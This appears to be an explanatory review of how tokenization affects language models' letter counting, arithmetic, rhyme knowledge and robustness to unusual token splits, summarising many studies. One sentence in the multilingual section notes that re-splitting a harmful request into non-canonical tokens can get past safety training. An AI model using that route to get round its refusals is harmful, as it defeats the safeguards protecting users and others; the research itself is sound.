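In 2024, leading chatbots often said that "strawberry" contains two r's, when it has three. This is the best-known failure that people blame on tokenization. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) reports that all the models it covers struggled with simple questions about the letters in words. For *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words, and it failed on a significant share of them.

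The popular explanation is that a language model can't see letters, because it receives only a number for each token. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) explains more precisely that to count the r's in "strawberry", a model has to know how many r's each token contains. If it doesn't know this about the first token, "str", its total will be wrong however well it counts.

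*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) comes to the opposite conclusion, that the main problem is the counting itself. Most errors in that study involved letters that occur more than once in a word. The paper offers three possible reasons, one of which involves tokens. GPT-4o's vocabulary contains "berry", and a model that hasn't learned that this token has two r's will probably miscount the r's in every word that contains it. The model may also know the letters of each token but add them up wrongly, or it may tend to answer zero or one because those answers are usually right. The first would be a failure to learn the letters in a token, while the other two would be failures to use what the model has learned.

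### A sum over tokens

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, gives a short argument that tokenization can't make letter counting impossible. Suppose a text consists of the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, and write #r(t) for the number of r's in t. Then

#r(t₁t₂…tₙ) = #r(t₁) + #r(t₂) + … + #r(tₙ),

because every r in the text lies inside exactly one token. If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the sum is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. If it splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry", the sum is 0 + 1 + 2, which is also 3.

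Boman states this only for ASCII characters, which include the unaccented English letters. Each is a single byte, so it always lies inside one token. The sum would miss a multi-byte character, such as 안, whenever its bytes are split between two tokens.

For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and an alphabet of 26 letters, a table of each token's letter counts has 5.2 million entries, nearly all of them 0 or 1. That is small for a network with billions of weights. To count a letter in a word, a model that had learned the table would only need to add the entries for the word's tokens.

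The same approach works for finding a letter, but it needs a bigger table. Counting from 0, the last r in "strawberry" is at position 8, which is the combined length of the tokens before "berry" (3 + 2) plus the position of the last r inside "berry" (3). So the model must have learned each token's length and the positions of its letters, as well as how many of each letter it has. Counting the *different* letters in a word is harder in another way, because adding the tokens' counts can include the same letter more than once. The tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" have three, two and four different letters, but "strawberry" has eight rather than nine, since "str" and "berry" share the r.

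The letters of "strawberry" therefore reach the model in a form that determines the answer, and the fault can't lie in missing input. But the argument establishes only what a network could do, and Boman stresses that it doesn't show what any trained model has learned. Boman reports no experiments but proposes three predictions to test:

- Accuracy changes when the same word reaches the model as a different valid sequence of tokens.
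- Accuracy falls as words get longer or repeat the letter more often, even when the number of tokens and the familiarity of the word stay the same.
- A correct spelling placed in the model's context before it answers improves the count, and a corrupted spelling makes it worse.

### What goes along with a wrong answer

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) ran the largest test of the second prediction. They drew 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a large collection of text and asked seven models four kinds of question. The models had to reply with only a number, so they couldn't spell the word out first. The average score was 50.3%.

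| Task | Example | Right answer | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | s in "mississippi" | 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon" | 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find the first occurrence | e in "cheese", counting from 0 | 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find the last occurrence | n in "cinnamon", counting from 0 | 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The "strawberry" question was the easiest of the four tasks. This fits the argument above, since counting a letter requires only one number per token and the other tasks require more.

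Uzan and Pinter then measured how properties of each question correlated with accuracy. The correlation coefficient is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation and −1 or 1 when one exactly determines the other. The table gives the coefficients averaged over the seven models. A negative number means that accuracy falls as the property grows.

| Property | Count a letter | Find the first | Find the last |
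|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | −0.209 | −0.185 | −0.185 |
| The right answer itself | −0.307 | −0.306 | 0.071 |
| Number of tokens in the word | −0.048 | 0.000 | −0.039 |
| Length of the token that holds the letter | not applicable | −0.230 | −0.148 |

Counting errors became more common as the letter occurred more often and as the word got longer, but they were almost unrelated to the number of tokens. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the number of tokens was 0.009, compared with −0.340 for the true count. In the two location tasks, the length of the token containing the letter did matter. It was the best predictor of GPT-4o's errors (−0.245 and −0.259), but not of the average model's. One would expect this if models have learned roughly which letters a token contains but have learned their order less well.

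The near-zero correlation with the number of tokens is weaker evidence against a tokenization effect than it looks. Strings of at most ten characters usually have only a few tokens, so the number of tokens varied little. Uzan and Pinter also didn't measure whether a repeated letter falls inside one token, which is more relevant than the number of tokens if a model hasn't learned, for example, that "berry" has two r's. Words with doubled letters have high true counts, so part of the correlation with the true count could be a tokenization effect.

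Uzan and Pinter's comparison of models suggests that particular tokens don't cause the counting errors. If they did, models with the same tokenizer should fail on many of the same words. GPT-4o shares its tokenizer with GPT-4o mini, and Llama 3.1 shares one with Llama 3.3, yet Uzan and Pinter found negligible overlap between the counting errors of different models. Errors in finding a letter's last occurrence did overlap substantially for most models.

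The weaker models' scores may also partly reflect a habit of giving the same answer. Mistral 7B got 71.7% of the counting questions right, ten points more than Llama 3.3 70B, which is ten times its size. But its accuracy fell steeply as the true count rose (a correlation of −0.531), as would happen if it mostly answered "one". Short strings seldom repeat a letter, so that answer would often be correct.

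All seven models date from 2024 or earlier. None of them was a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

### Writing the letters out

Reasoning models greatly changed the results. When a model writes "b, e, r, r, y", each letter usually becomes a separate token. Boman points out that the model's later steps then take these tokens as input, so they receive the word as separate letters.

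*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) measured how much this helps on ten practical tasks that depend on individual characters. Two subtasks simulate typing. In the encoding task, the model writes a word as it would appear on the screen after each keystroke, so "maintainability" begins with "m", "ma" and "mai". In the decoding task, the model receives a series of keystrokes, including backspaces, and gives the final text.

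| Model | Encoding | Decoding | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 0% | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 100% | 1,011 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 0% | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 94% | 2,102 |

GPT-5 solved nearly everything but wrote about 46 times as many tokens as GPT-4. A finer tokenizer can't explain the improvement, because GPT-5's vocabulary is about twice as large as GPT-4's. The two models differ in many other ways, though, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 make a cleaner comparison. They share a base model and tokenizer, but R1, the reasoning model, scored 94 points higher on decoding.

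GPT-4 can build up 90% of words letter by letter in the encoding task, so it has learned how most of them are spelled. Its failure at decoding must then come largely from something else, such as difficulty keeping track of the edits without writing anything down.

Hou and colleagues also tested OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini at high and low reasoning settings. They describe a sharp drop in accuracy, but its size depends on the task.

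| Task | Score, high setting | Score, low setting | Tokens, high | Tokens, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes | 97% | 95% | 1,997 | 676 |
| Find diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 97% | 42% | 15,259 | 2,310 |
| Compare two key fingerprints drawn in characters | 0.95 | 0.58 | 7,237 | 2,744 |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 38% | 14% | 24,118 | 3,404 |

(The fingerprint scores are F1 scores, which combine how many of the real differences the model found with how many of its reported differences were real. A perfect score is 1.)

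Cutting o4-mini's reasoning by two thirds caused almost no drop in performance on single words, but a much larger one on the board and fingerprint tasks. In Gomoku, players try to get five stones in a row, and a tokenizer often merges several squares of a printed board into one token. To follow a diagonal, the model has to work out where each stone lies inside its token and then line up the rows. These tasks matter more in practice than "strawberry", since agents often work with tables and maps in plain text.

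Writing out a word's letters helps only models that can already do so reliably. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, got 2% on the encoding task, and a version trained to reason like R1 got 0%. When Hou and colleagues forced that reasoning version to think for longer about DNA and protein sequences, its results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then got worse. Small models like these seem to have trouble learning about letters as well as using what they have learned.

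### From "strawberry" to longer counts

By November 2025, the leading models answered the original question correctly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows screenshots from that month in which small changes to the question still misled ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini failed when the word had an extra r and a parenthesis. The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the "strawberry" question itself. These examples were selected from a few attempts to trip the models up, so they don't show how often the models fail. They suggest that "strawberry" is no longer a good test word, because a model can now get it right without counting.

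Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested 205 models, including newer ones such as Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the related task of counting identical items in a series, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas between. They define a model's counting capacity as roughly the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, with only isolated errors before that, and then failed within a narrow range of lengths.

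A capacity of 50 is more than enough for any ordinary English word. The results still bear on tokenization, because these models fail at counting even when the items are separate and visible. The format also mattered. One leading model counted to 89 with commas between the letters but only to 19 with section signs (§). Across 16 models and 11 such formats, though, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity and differences between formats for only 6%.

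In 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off, turning it on changed capacity by a median of zero, even though it used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan's explanation is that written notes help only if the model can tie each note to a place in the text. A model that spells "strawberry" can match each letter it writes to a place in the word, but nothing in a row of identical a's shows which one the model noted last.

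### Letter counts inside the network

A model that gives the wrong count may still contain the right one internally. Researchers look for it with linear probes. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, and a probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the text from those numbers. Hou and colleagues used probes to predict how often each letter occurs in a word from Qwen 2.5 7B's hidden states at the word's last token. The predictions improved sharply within the first two or three layers, as information from the earlier tokens arrived. They were more accurate for normal words than for misspelled ones, and least accurate for random letters.

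*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, April 2026) compared such predictions with the models' answers. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters had to complete sentences like "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" in a single step. The answers to the 10,000 questions were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

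The models did little better than that. Those without instruction training scored close to 33%. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Each number was the correct answer equally often, so always answering "1" would be right only a third of the time, which may be why these scores are much lower than CharBench's. The larger models did no better, and instruction training raised accuracy only to around 40%.

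Yet the probes recovered the right count more than 90% of the time at single tokens in the early layers, and more than 80% of the time at the word's last token. Datta and colleagues tested them on tokens and words that weren't in the probes' training data, so they can't simply have memorized the answers. The probes also recovered the correct count when the model went on to give a wrong one.

To find where the models stopped favoring the right answer, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the hidden states of earlier layers to show what it would have answered at that point. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the last layer raised the probability of the habitual "1" by about 30%. In the Llama model of the same size, it raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 7% on average. They conclude that these models encode the right answer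 in early layers and suppress it in late ones.

The evidence for late suppression is good, but late suppression doesn't fully explain the errors. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the probes were right less than 80% of the time, so some of the information had faded before the last layers could suppress it. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Dai and Fan tested this for counts of identical items in six open models. When they changed the part of the final hidden state that their probe relied on, the models' answers stayed the same in almost all cases. Shifting the count at all the item positions, midway through the network, changed the answers in three of the six models. A probe may therefore find the count in one place while the model draws its answer from another.

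### Lists in which every item is visible

Counting whole words instead of letters removes spelling from the problem. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (May 2026), Venkatesh asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Each word was exactly one token, so the models had only ten tokens to count. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 8, every time. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Putting commas between the words corrected the answer in two of the three failing models.

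Venkatesh traced the wrong numbers to a block about nine tenths of the way through the network, while a probe could still recover the right count almost perfectly. The evidence that this block overwrites a correct count is weakened by the probe's training prompts, which differed only in the number of repeated words, so the probe may have picked up prompt length rather than a count. It is also weakened by a test in Llama 3.2 1B, where switching the block off changed some of the wrong answers but never produced the right one. Whether or not the block overwrites a correct count, these models miscounted items that tokenization hadn't obscured.

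In September 2026, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues varied the number of tokens per item in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*. They gave seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. Some lists contained common words, and others contained random strings of consonants and digits with about four times as many tokens per item. If splitting items into more tokens made counting harder, the random strings should have caused more errors.

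All seven models counted lists of random strings more accurately than lists of common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, got 92% of the random-string lists right but only 70% of the common-word lists. This shows that extra tokens aren't the main obstacle in this task, though not that they help, because the random strings were also more distinctive and may have been easier to keep apart.

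The wrong answers also differed between models in ways that the input can't explain. Qwen 2.5 32B counted lists of ten common words correctly every time but lists of eleven only 5% of the time, when it tended to output "12". Llama 3.1 70B usually undercounted. When a model was wrong, a probe could still recover the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled answers.

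Ait Hou and colleagues tried to correct the errors by scaling down the output of a late block. This fixed 20% to 25% of the relevant errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. In Qwen 2.5 32B, it fixed 84 wrong answers but also made 182 correct answers wrong. Asking the model to list the items before giving the number worked far better, bringing accuracy to 97% to 100% in the three models they tested.

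### Rhymes and syllables

Some questions about words concern their sound, which spelling only partly determines. "Cough" and "tough" look alike but don't rhyme, so a model that could see every letter would still have to learn pronunciation from other evidence. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (Liao and Shi, April 2026) studies how tokenization affects this learning in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

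Liao and Shi first put slashes between the letters of words, so that "boy" became "b/o/y" and each letter got its own token. Probes then classified word pairs as rhyming or not more accurately, with their best accuracy rising from about 66% to 79% in GPT-2 and from 80% to 85% in Llama 3.1 8B. But when they asked models directly whether the words rhyme, the slashes didn't reliably improve the answers.

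Their second experiment compares token boundaries with syllable boundaries. A word of n + 1 letters has n gaps between letters, and at each gap the tokenizer either cuts or doesn't, as does the division into syllables. Liao and Shi's measure, the syllabification-tokenization alignment distance (STAD), is

STAD = (gaps where only one of the two cuts) / n.

"Musical" has six gaps between its letters. Its syllables are mu·si·cal, and a tokenizer might split it into mus·ical. The two splits differ at three gaps, so the distance is 3/6, or 0.5.

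Probes predicted the number of syllables better for words with a distance of 0 than for words with a distance above 0.25. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, they explained about 94% of the variation in the first group and 79% in the second. Part of this gap may be an artifact. When tokens and syllables match exactly, a word has as many tokens as syllables, so a probe can succeed by counting tokens, without any information about sound. Counting tokens doesn't explain the advantage in predicting pronunciation, but that advantage was smaller and didn't appear in every model. Words whose tokens and syllables don't match also tend to have more relatives in other languages, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

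Llama 3.1 8B's tokenizer made the sounds of words harder to learn, but training improved the model's answers about them without changing how words are split. Liao and Shi trained the model on 1,200 examples about rhymes, syllables and pronunciation, mixed with 3,000 general conversations, some of which included phonetic spellings. It improved on all three kinds of question and lost about one percentage point on each of two general benchmarks.

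### Which failures tokenization explains

Tokenization is the best explanation for errors in locating characters. These errors grow with the length of the token that holds the letter, and tasks such as reading a printed board become difficult when one token covers several squares. Tokenization also explains why models need to spell words out. A model that received letters one by one would not need to convert tokens into letters first, and in experiments, models count better with character-level input.

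Tokenization can't explain why models miscount whole words in a list, answer "1" whatever the word, or count ten items correctly but not eleven. Those are failures to count or to turn an internal count into an answer, and a new tokenizer alone probably wouldn't fix them.

The original "strawberry" error lies between these two groups. An older model may never have learned that "berry" has two r's, or it may have learned this and still said "two". Spelling the word out helps, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because it both supplies the missing letters and gives the model more steps in which to count. To separate these two effects, Boman suggests placing different texts in the model's context before it answers: the correct spelling, a spelling with one letter wrong, and irrelevant text of the same length. If irrelevant text helped as much as the correct spelling, the model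 would mainly have needed more steps. If only the correct spelling helped, and "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-y" brought the answer back to two, the model would be counting the letters in its context.

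## The same text split into different tokens

Two words with different tokens usually also differ in length, spelling and familiarity, which makes it hard to tell what caused an error. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the same text in different ways. If a model answers a question about "lowest" differently when the word is split into low·est than when it is split into l·o·w·e·s·t, the split must be the cause, because the letters, the question and the model's weights are the same.

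This experiment requires direct access to the model's input tokens, because a chatbot's tokenizer always produces the canonical split of what a user types. Models can still receive unusual splits in practice, for instance when developers remove entries from a vocabulary after training or when GlitchPatch replaces a glitch token with smaller pieces.

### Random splits on twenty benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues tested three open models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. All three were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further on example requests and responses. Each model received the same prompts in canonical tokens, in single characters, and in a random split that cut some canonical tokens into smaller ones.

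Every possible split had to be equally likely to be drawn. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, the first token of "newest" can be the whole word, "n", "ne" or "new". Each of the last three leaves three ways to split the rest, so there are ten splits in all. A program that chose evenly among the four first tokens would keep the word whole a quarter of the time. Zheng and colleagues' program weights each first token by the number of splits that start with it, so it keeps "newest" whole one time in ten.

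Of the 20 benchmarks, 11 are multiple-choice tests and 9 require a short written answer. Their subjects range from school science to competition mathematics. The table gives each model's retention, which is its score on the new split as a percentage of its score on canonical tokens.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters | Single characters, multiple choice | Single characters, short answers |
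|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 59.2% | 65.4% |

These scores are high for input that almost never appeared in the models' training. Qwen also did well in Chinese, where splitting text into single characters lowered its score by 3.6 points on one benchmark and 2 on another. The models with the best ordinary scores retained the most performance, although three models are too few to establish a rule.

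Retention makes the weaker results look better than they are, because a model that only guesses still gets some multiple-choice questions right. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with four options, OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text was split into single characters. That is 42% retention, but guessing would score 25%, so the model had lost most of its ability to answer these questions. Even Qwen fell from 72.4% to 45.8% on the Winograd test, which has two options per question, so guessing would score 50%.

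All three models did better when they wrote out an answer than when they only picked a letter. They nearly always wrote in canonical tokens, however the prompt was split. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this helped, because each new word of a written answer follows some text in canonical tokens.

The more tokens a prompt had compared with its canonical version, the lower the average retention. To vary how finely they split the prompts, Zheng and colleagues used BPE-dropout, a 2020 method that applies the usual list of merges but skips each one with a set probability. If it skips the merge that forms "est", for example, "lowest" becomes low·es·t.

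### Why base models produce garbled text

Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, failed badly at the same task. One base model received a recipe request, split into single characters, from someone who liked to host guests. It replied that it was glad "you enjoy haviin gauests at your hoome". For the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, at most 32% of the words in replies to such prompts were among the 10,000 most common English words. Most of the improvement over base models came with the first stage of instruction tuning.

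Zheng and colleagues tested which part of that training mattered by tuning a small base model, Llama 3.2 1B, several times with one change each time. After normal tuning, 79% of its words were common English words. A plain "Question" and "Answer" layout also worked. But when they ran the request and response together with no marker between them, the share fell to 7%. It was 18% when they kept the markers but replaced the requests and responses with ordinary passages cut in two. The model apparently has to learn that the prompt and the reply are separate pieces of writing by different people.

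Zheng and colleagues propose that models treat an unusual split like bad spelling. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it produces more bad spelling, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however badly the user writes. Two tests on Llama 3.1 8B support this. When asked to repeat a word given letter by letter, the base version succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned version 92.0%. The base model can therefore usually identify the words, and its garbled text comes mainly from how it uses them. In the second test, the models had to pick the misspelled word from a pair containing a correct word split into single letters and a misspelled word in canonical tokens. They scored 48.2% and 55.8%, about what guessing would give. This fits the explanation without proving it, because a model that was just poor at spotting misspellings would also score near 50%.

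### Splits that work better than the usual one

A model sometimes performs better with a split other than the canonical one. Zheng and colleagues chose four tasks in which another split seemed likely to help Llama 3.1 8B, and it helped on all four.

| Task | New split | Canonical tokens | New split's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| List words whose first letters spell an acronym | single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
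| Choose the right description of a piece of code | single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | groups of three digits from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The counting result confirms Boman's first prediction, that accuracy changes when the same word is split into different tokens. Every word in the test was normally a single token, so the new split revealed letters that had been completely hidden. Yet the model still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Most of its errors must therefore have another cause, which fits CharBench's finding that counting errors hardly depend on the number of tokens. The gain may slightly understate how much visible letters help, because the rest of the prompt was also split into single characters, which usually lowers accuracy.

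The gain on code is harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from more direct access to the characters, but spelling seems to matter much less for describing what a program does than for counting letters.

### Grouping digits from the right

The biggest gain, in arithmetic, came from grouping digits from the right, as people do with commas, instead of from the left. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, had already studied this difference in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of their sums shows why it matters:

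| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830·208·0 | 8·302·080 |
| Second number | 352·945·6 | 3·529·456 |
| Sum | 118·315·36 | 11·831·536 |

On the right, each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens above it: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, and 8 + 3 = 11. Other sums would also need a carry from the next group. On the left, the answer is one digit longer than the numbers above it, so its groups don't line up with theirs. The first groups add up to 830 + 352 = 1182, and a carry from the second groups makes this 1183. Only 118 fits into the first token of the answer. The 3 starts the next token, followed by the 15 from the second groups, and the remaining digits shift in the same way.

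GPT-3.5 got 75.6% of such sums right when the digits were grouped from the left, as usual, and 97.8% when they were grouped from the right. OpenAI's service accepts only text, so Singh and Strouse added commas to force the grouping from the right. Other separators, such as # and $, worked about as well, so the benefit didn't depend on commas being a familiar way to write numbers. Separators that kept the grouping from the left didn't help, which rules out the extra tokens as the cause.

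The errors fit this explanation. When the answer was as long as one of the two numbers, the groups lined up and both groupings did about equally well. When it was longer than both, GPT-3.5's accuracy with the usual grouping dropped to 8.25%. Nearly all of its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In the example, the fourth digit is the 3 that had to move. The number of carries made no clear difference. When Singh and Strouse had the model rewrite each problem with commas before solving it, it did nearly as well as when they supplied the commas. So it had all the digits in usable form but didn't regroup them unless prompted to.

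Newer models still have this problem to some degree. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that GPT-5, whose tokenizer also groups digits from the left, adds long numbers significantly more accurately when their length is a multiple of three. At those lengths, grouping from the left and grouping from the right split a number in the same places.

Developers can avoid the mismatch by giving every digit its own token, as *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports for Qwen and the early Llama models, or by grouping digits from the right. The company Arcee grouped digits from the right for its Trinity Large model. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the text-matching pattern used to find the groups was so slow on long strings of digits that a single document could take minutes to tokenize. Arcee solved this by first cutting the strings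 into stretches of at most 510 digits and then grouping each stretch in simpler steps.

*TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, includes a score for whether a tokenizer cuts numbers where commas would go. The score combines the share of cuts that fall at comma positions with the share of comma positions that the tokenizer cuts. In 8302080, commas would go after the first and fourth digits. Grouping digits in threes from the left cuts after the third and sixth, so it scores 0, while grouping from the right scores 1. Splitting the number into single digits would score 0.5, because four of the six cuts are in other places. That seems too harsh, given that controlled experiments cited in the value-aware paper found single digits best for arithmetic.

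Adding commas to numbers in the prompt doesn't help every model either. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), some models did as well or better with correctly placed commas, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse with formatted numbers. Its tokenizer appears to split numbers into single digits, so commas have no grouping to correct and only make the input longer.

### How models rebuild words from letters

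A model that has only ever received "natural" as one token might work with the letters throughout when given n·a·t·u·r·a·l, or it might first put the word back together and then carry on as usual. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, found strong evidence that models put the word back together. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B on four of Zheng and colleagues' question sets.

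At each layer, they compared the hidden state at every letter with the model's table of input embeddings and listed the five tokens that matched best. They then checked how many of the text's canonical tokens appeared anywhere in those lists. If T is the set of canonical tokens and P the set of listed ones, the recovery score is

R = |T ∩ P| / |T|.

For "lowest" in the toy vocabulary, T contains "low" and "est". If only "low" appears in the lists, R is 1/2. The best layer of each model scored between 51% and 97%, depending on the model and the questions, even though none of these tokens was in the input.

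Yang and colleagues ran two interventions to test whether the models use the recovered words. First, they removed the part of each hidden state that pointed in the direction of the recovered token. Accuracy dropped sharply when they started in the early layers and hardly at all when they started in the late ones, so the models seem to rebuild words early and then use them. Second, they stopped letters of the same canonical token from exchanging information in the first few layers, which lowered both the recovery score and the accuracy. The second result is more specific, because removing a word's meaning would probably lower accuracy however the word had been tokenized.

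The recovery score doesn't predict which models cope best, however.

| Model | Best recovery score | Points lost with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96–97% | 4–8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51–55% | 2–9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56–71% | 31–36 |

Llama recovered more words than Qwen but lost far more accuracy. This may be partly because Llama recovered only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the rest much later, when removing them no longer made a difference. But Yang and colleagues couldn't trace the differences between model families to any single design feature. The score may also miss words that a model stores in a form other than its input embeddings, which would explain why Qwen does well despite a low score.

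### Languages in which the split matters more

Zheng and colleagues' main tests were in English, which takes up a large part of most vocabularies. In July 2026, Ghosh and Jyothi extended the work to 27 languages and six benchmarks in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. Random splits lowered the average score by 23.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4% in Qwen3 8B and 9.9% in Gemma 3 12B. Splitting the text into single characters lowered it by 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively.

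Llama's loss with random splits was about twice the 12.3% in the English study. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmarks differ and Ghosh and Jyothi also allowed pieces that cross the usual token boundaries. Their comparison between languages doesn't have this problem. Qwen's accuracy stayed close to its usual level in English even with very fine splits, but fell much more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Gemma's accuracy fell steeply in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque.

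Random splits tended to cause larger losses in languages whose words the tokenizer normally cuts into more pieces. English questions with more tokens per word were also more likely to be answered incorrectly after a random split. Longer input doesn't fully explain the loss. Most of it remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits within 5% of the canonical length, so the position of the boundaries also matters.

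They caution that they can't separate the tokenizer's effect from the effect of how much training text each language had, since languages with little training text also tend to get few vocabulary entries. Larger models seem to do a little better. On one question-answering benchmark, the loss fell from 14.6% in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 10.8% in the 14-billion-parameter version.

The main comparison leaves out Tamil, Telugu, Bengali and six other languages because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, leaving few other splits to try. Such fine splitting, which is a stress test in English, is close to the normal input in these languages. The models have trained on that input, so the losses in other languages don't show how much it hurts performance in these nine.

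Safety training can also be less reliable on unusual splits, so a model may refuse a harmful request in its canonical tokens but comply when the same text is split differently.

### Words that share a token

*Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (Haslett, 2025) shows that models don't rebuild every word perfectly from its tokens. Even with canonical tokens, the way a word is split affects what it means to a model. In one experiment, Haslett asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B which of five words was unlike the others. A typical English set was "fermenting", "professing", "captioning", "enveloping" and "whimpering". All five end in "-ing", but GPT-4's tokenizer ends the first four with the token "ing" and the last with "pering".

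Across 12 European languages, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked the word with the different last token 34% of the time, and Llama picked it 26% of the time. When that word's last token matched the others, all three models picked it about 20% of the time, as expected by chance. The effect is moderate, but it was clear in English for all three models, so it isn't limited to languages with little training text.

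Chinese gave stronger results. Most Chinese characters contain a semantic radical, a component that often hints at the meaning, and Unicode lists characters by radical. Characters with the same radical therefore often start with the same bytes and the same token, but some characters with different radicals do too. For example, the characters for "camel" (骆) and "tailbone" (骶) start with the same GPT-4o token, although one contains the radical for "horse" and the other the radical for "bone". When asked whether two characters had the same radical, GPT-4o and Llama answered yes more often for pairs that shared only a first token than for pairs that shared only a radical. Sharing a first token also raised the models' ratings of how similar two characters were in meaning, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale for GPT-4o and 0.7 for Llama, after allowing for shared radicals and for how similarly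 people use the characters.

Making every character a single token wouldn't solve this, because it would remove a clue that GPT-4 was using. The model recognized a shared radical with 99% probability when each character was three single-byte tokens, but with only 22% when each was one token. Part of the difference may come from the same shortcut, because three-byte characters with the same radical nearly always share their first byte.

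Haslett, Chan and Hsiao (2025), in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, found the same tendency in 17 languages other than English. They compared GPT-4o's ratings of how closely two words are related with an older measure based on the contexts in which people use the words. The correlation was 0.22 for pairs that didn't share a token but only 0.05 for pairs that did. GPT-4o gave many pairs with a shared token high ratings even when they scored low on the older measure.

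Models have some reason to treat a shared token as a sign of related meaning. Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, examined tens of thousands of words in each of 41 languages and found that words with a common token are closer in meaning than chance would predict. People respond to similar cues. French readers recognize "morphine" faster after "aspirine", which shares the token "ine", than after "conclusion". Across 17 languages, a shared final token sped up recognition by more than the shared letters alone could explain. The models seem to have learned a cue that is right on average and to rely on it too much when it is wrong.

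### Training on varied splits

One remedy is to train a model on many splits of the same text. BPE-dropout can produce these splits. StochasTok, a more recent method, starts from the canonical tokens, picks one at random, replaces it with two smaller tokens, and repeats. The setting α controls the number of replacements. When α is 1, a 100-token text gets 100 replacements and ends up with 200 tokens.

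In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (April 2026), Steger, Li and colleagues tested how well this works by training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. When trained on canonical tokens alone, the model answered 94.0% of questions correctly on canonical input, but its accuracy was 29.8 points lower on random splits. When trained with StochasTok at α = 0.5 instead, it scored 94.8% on canonical input and 0.5 points lower on random splits.

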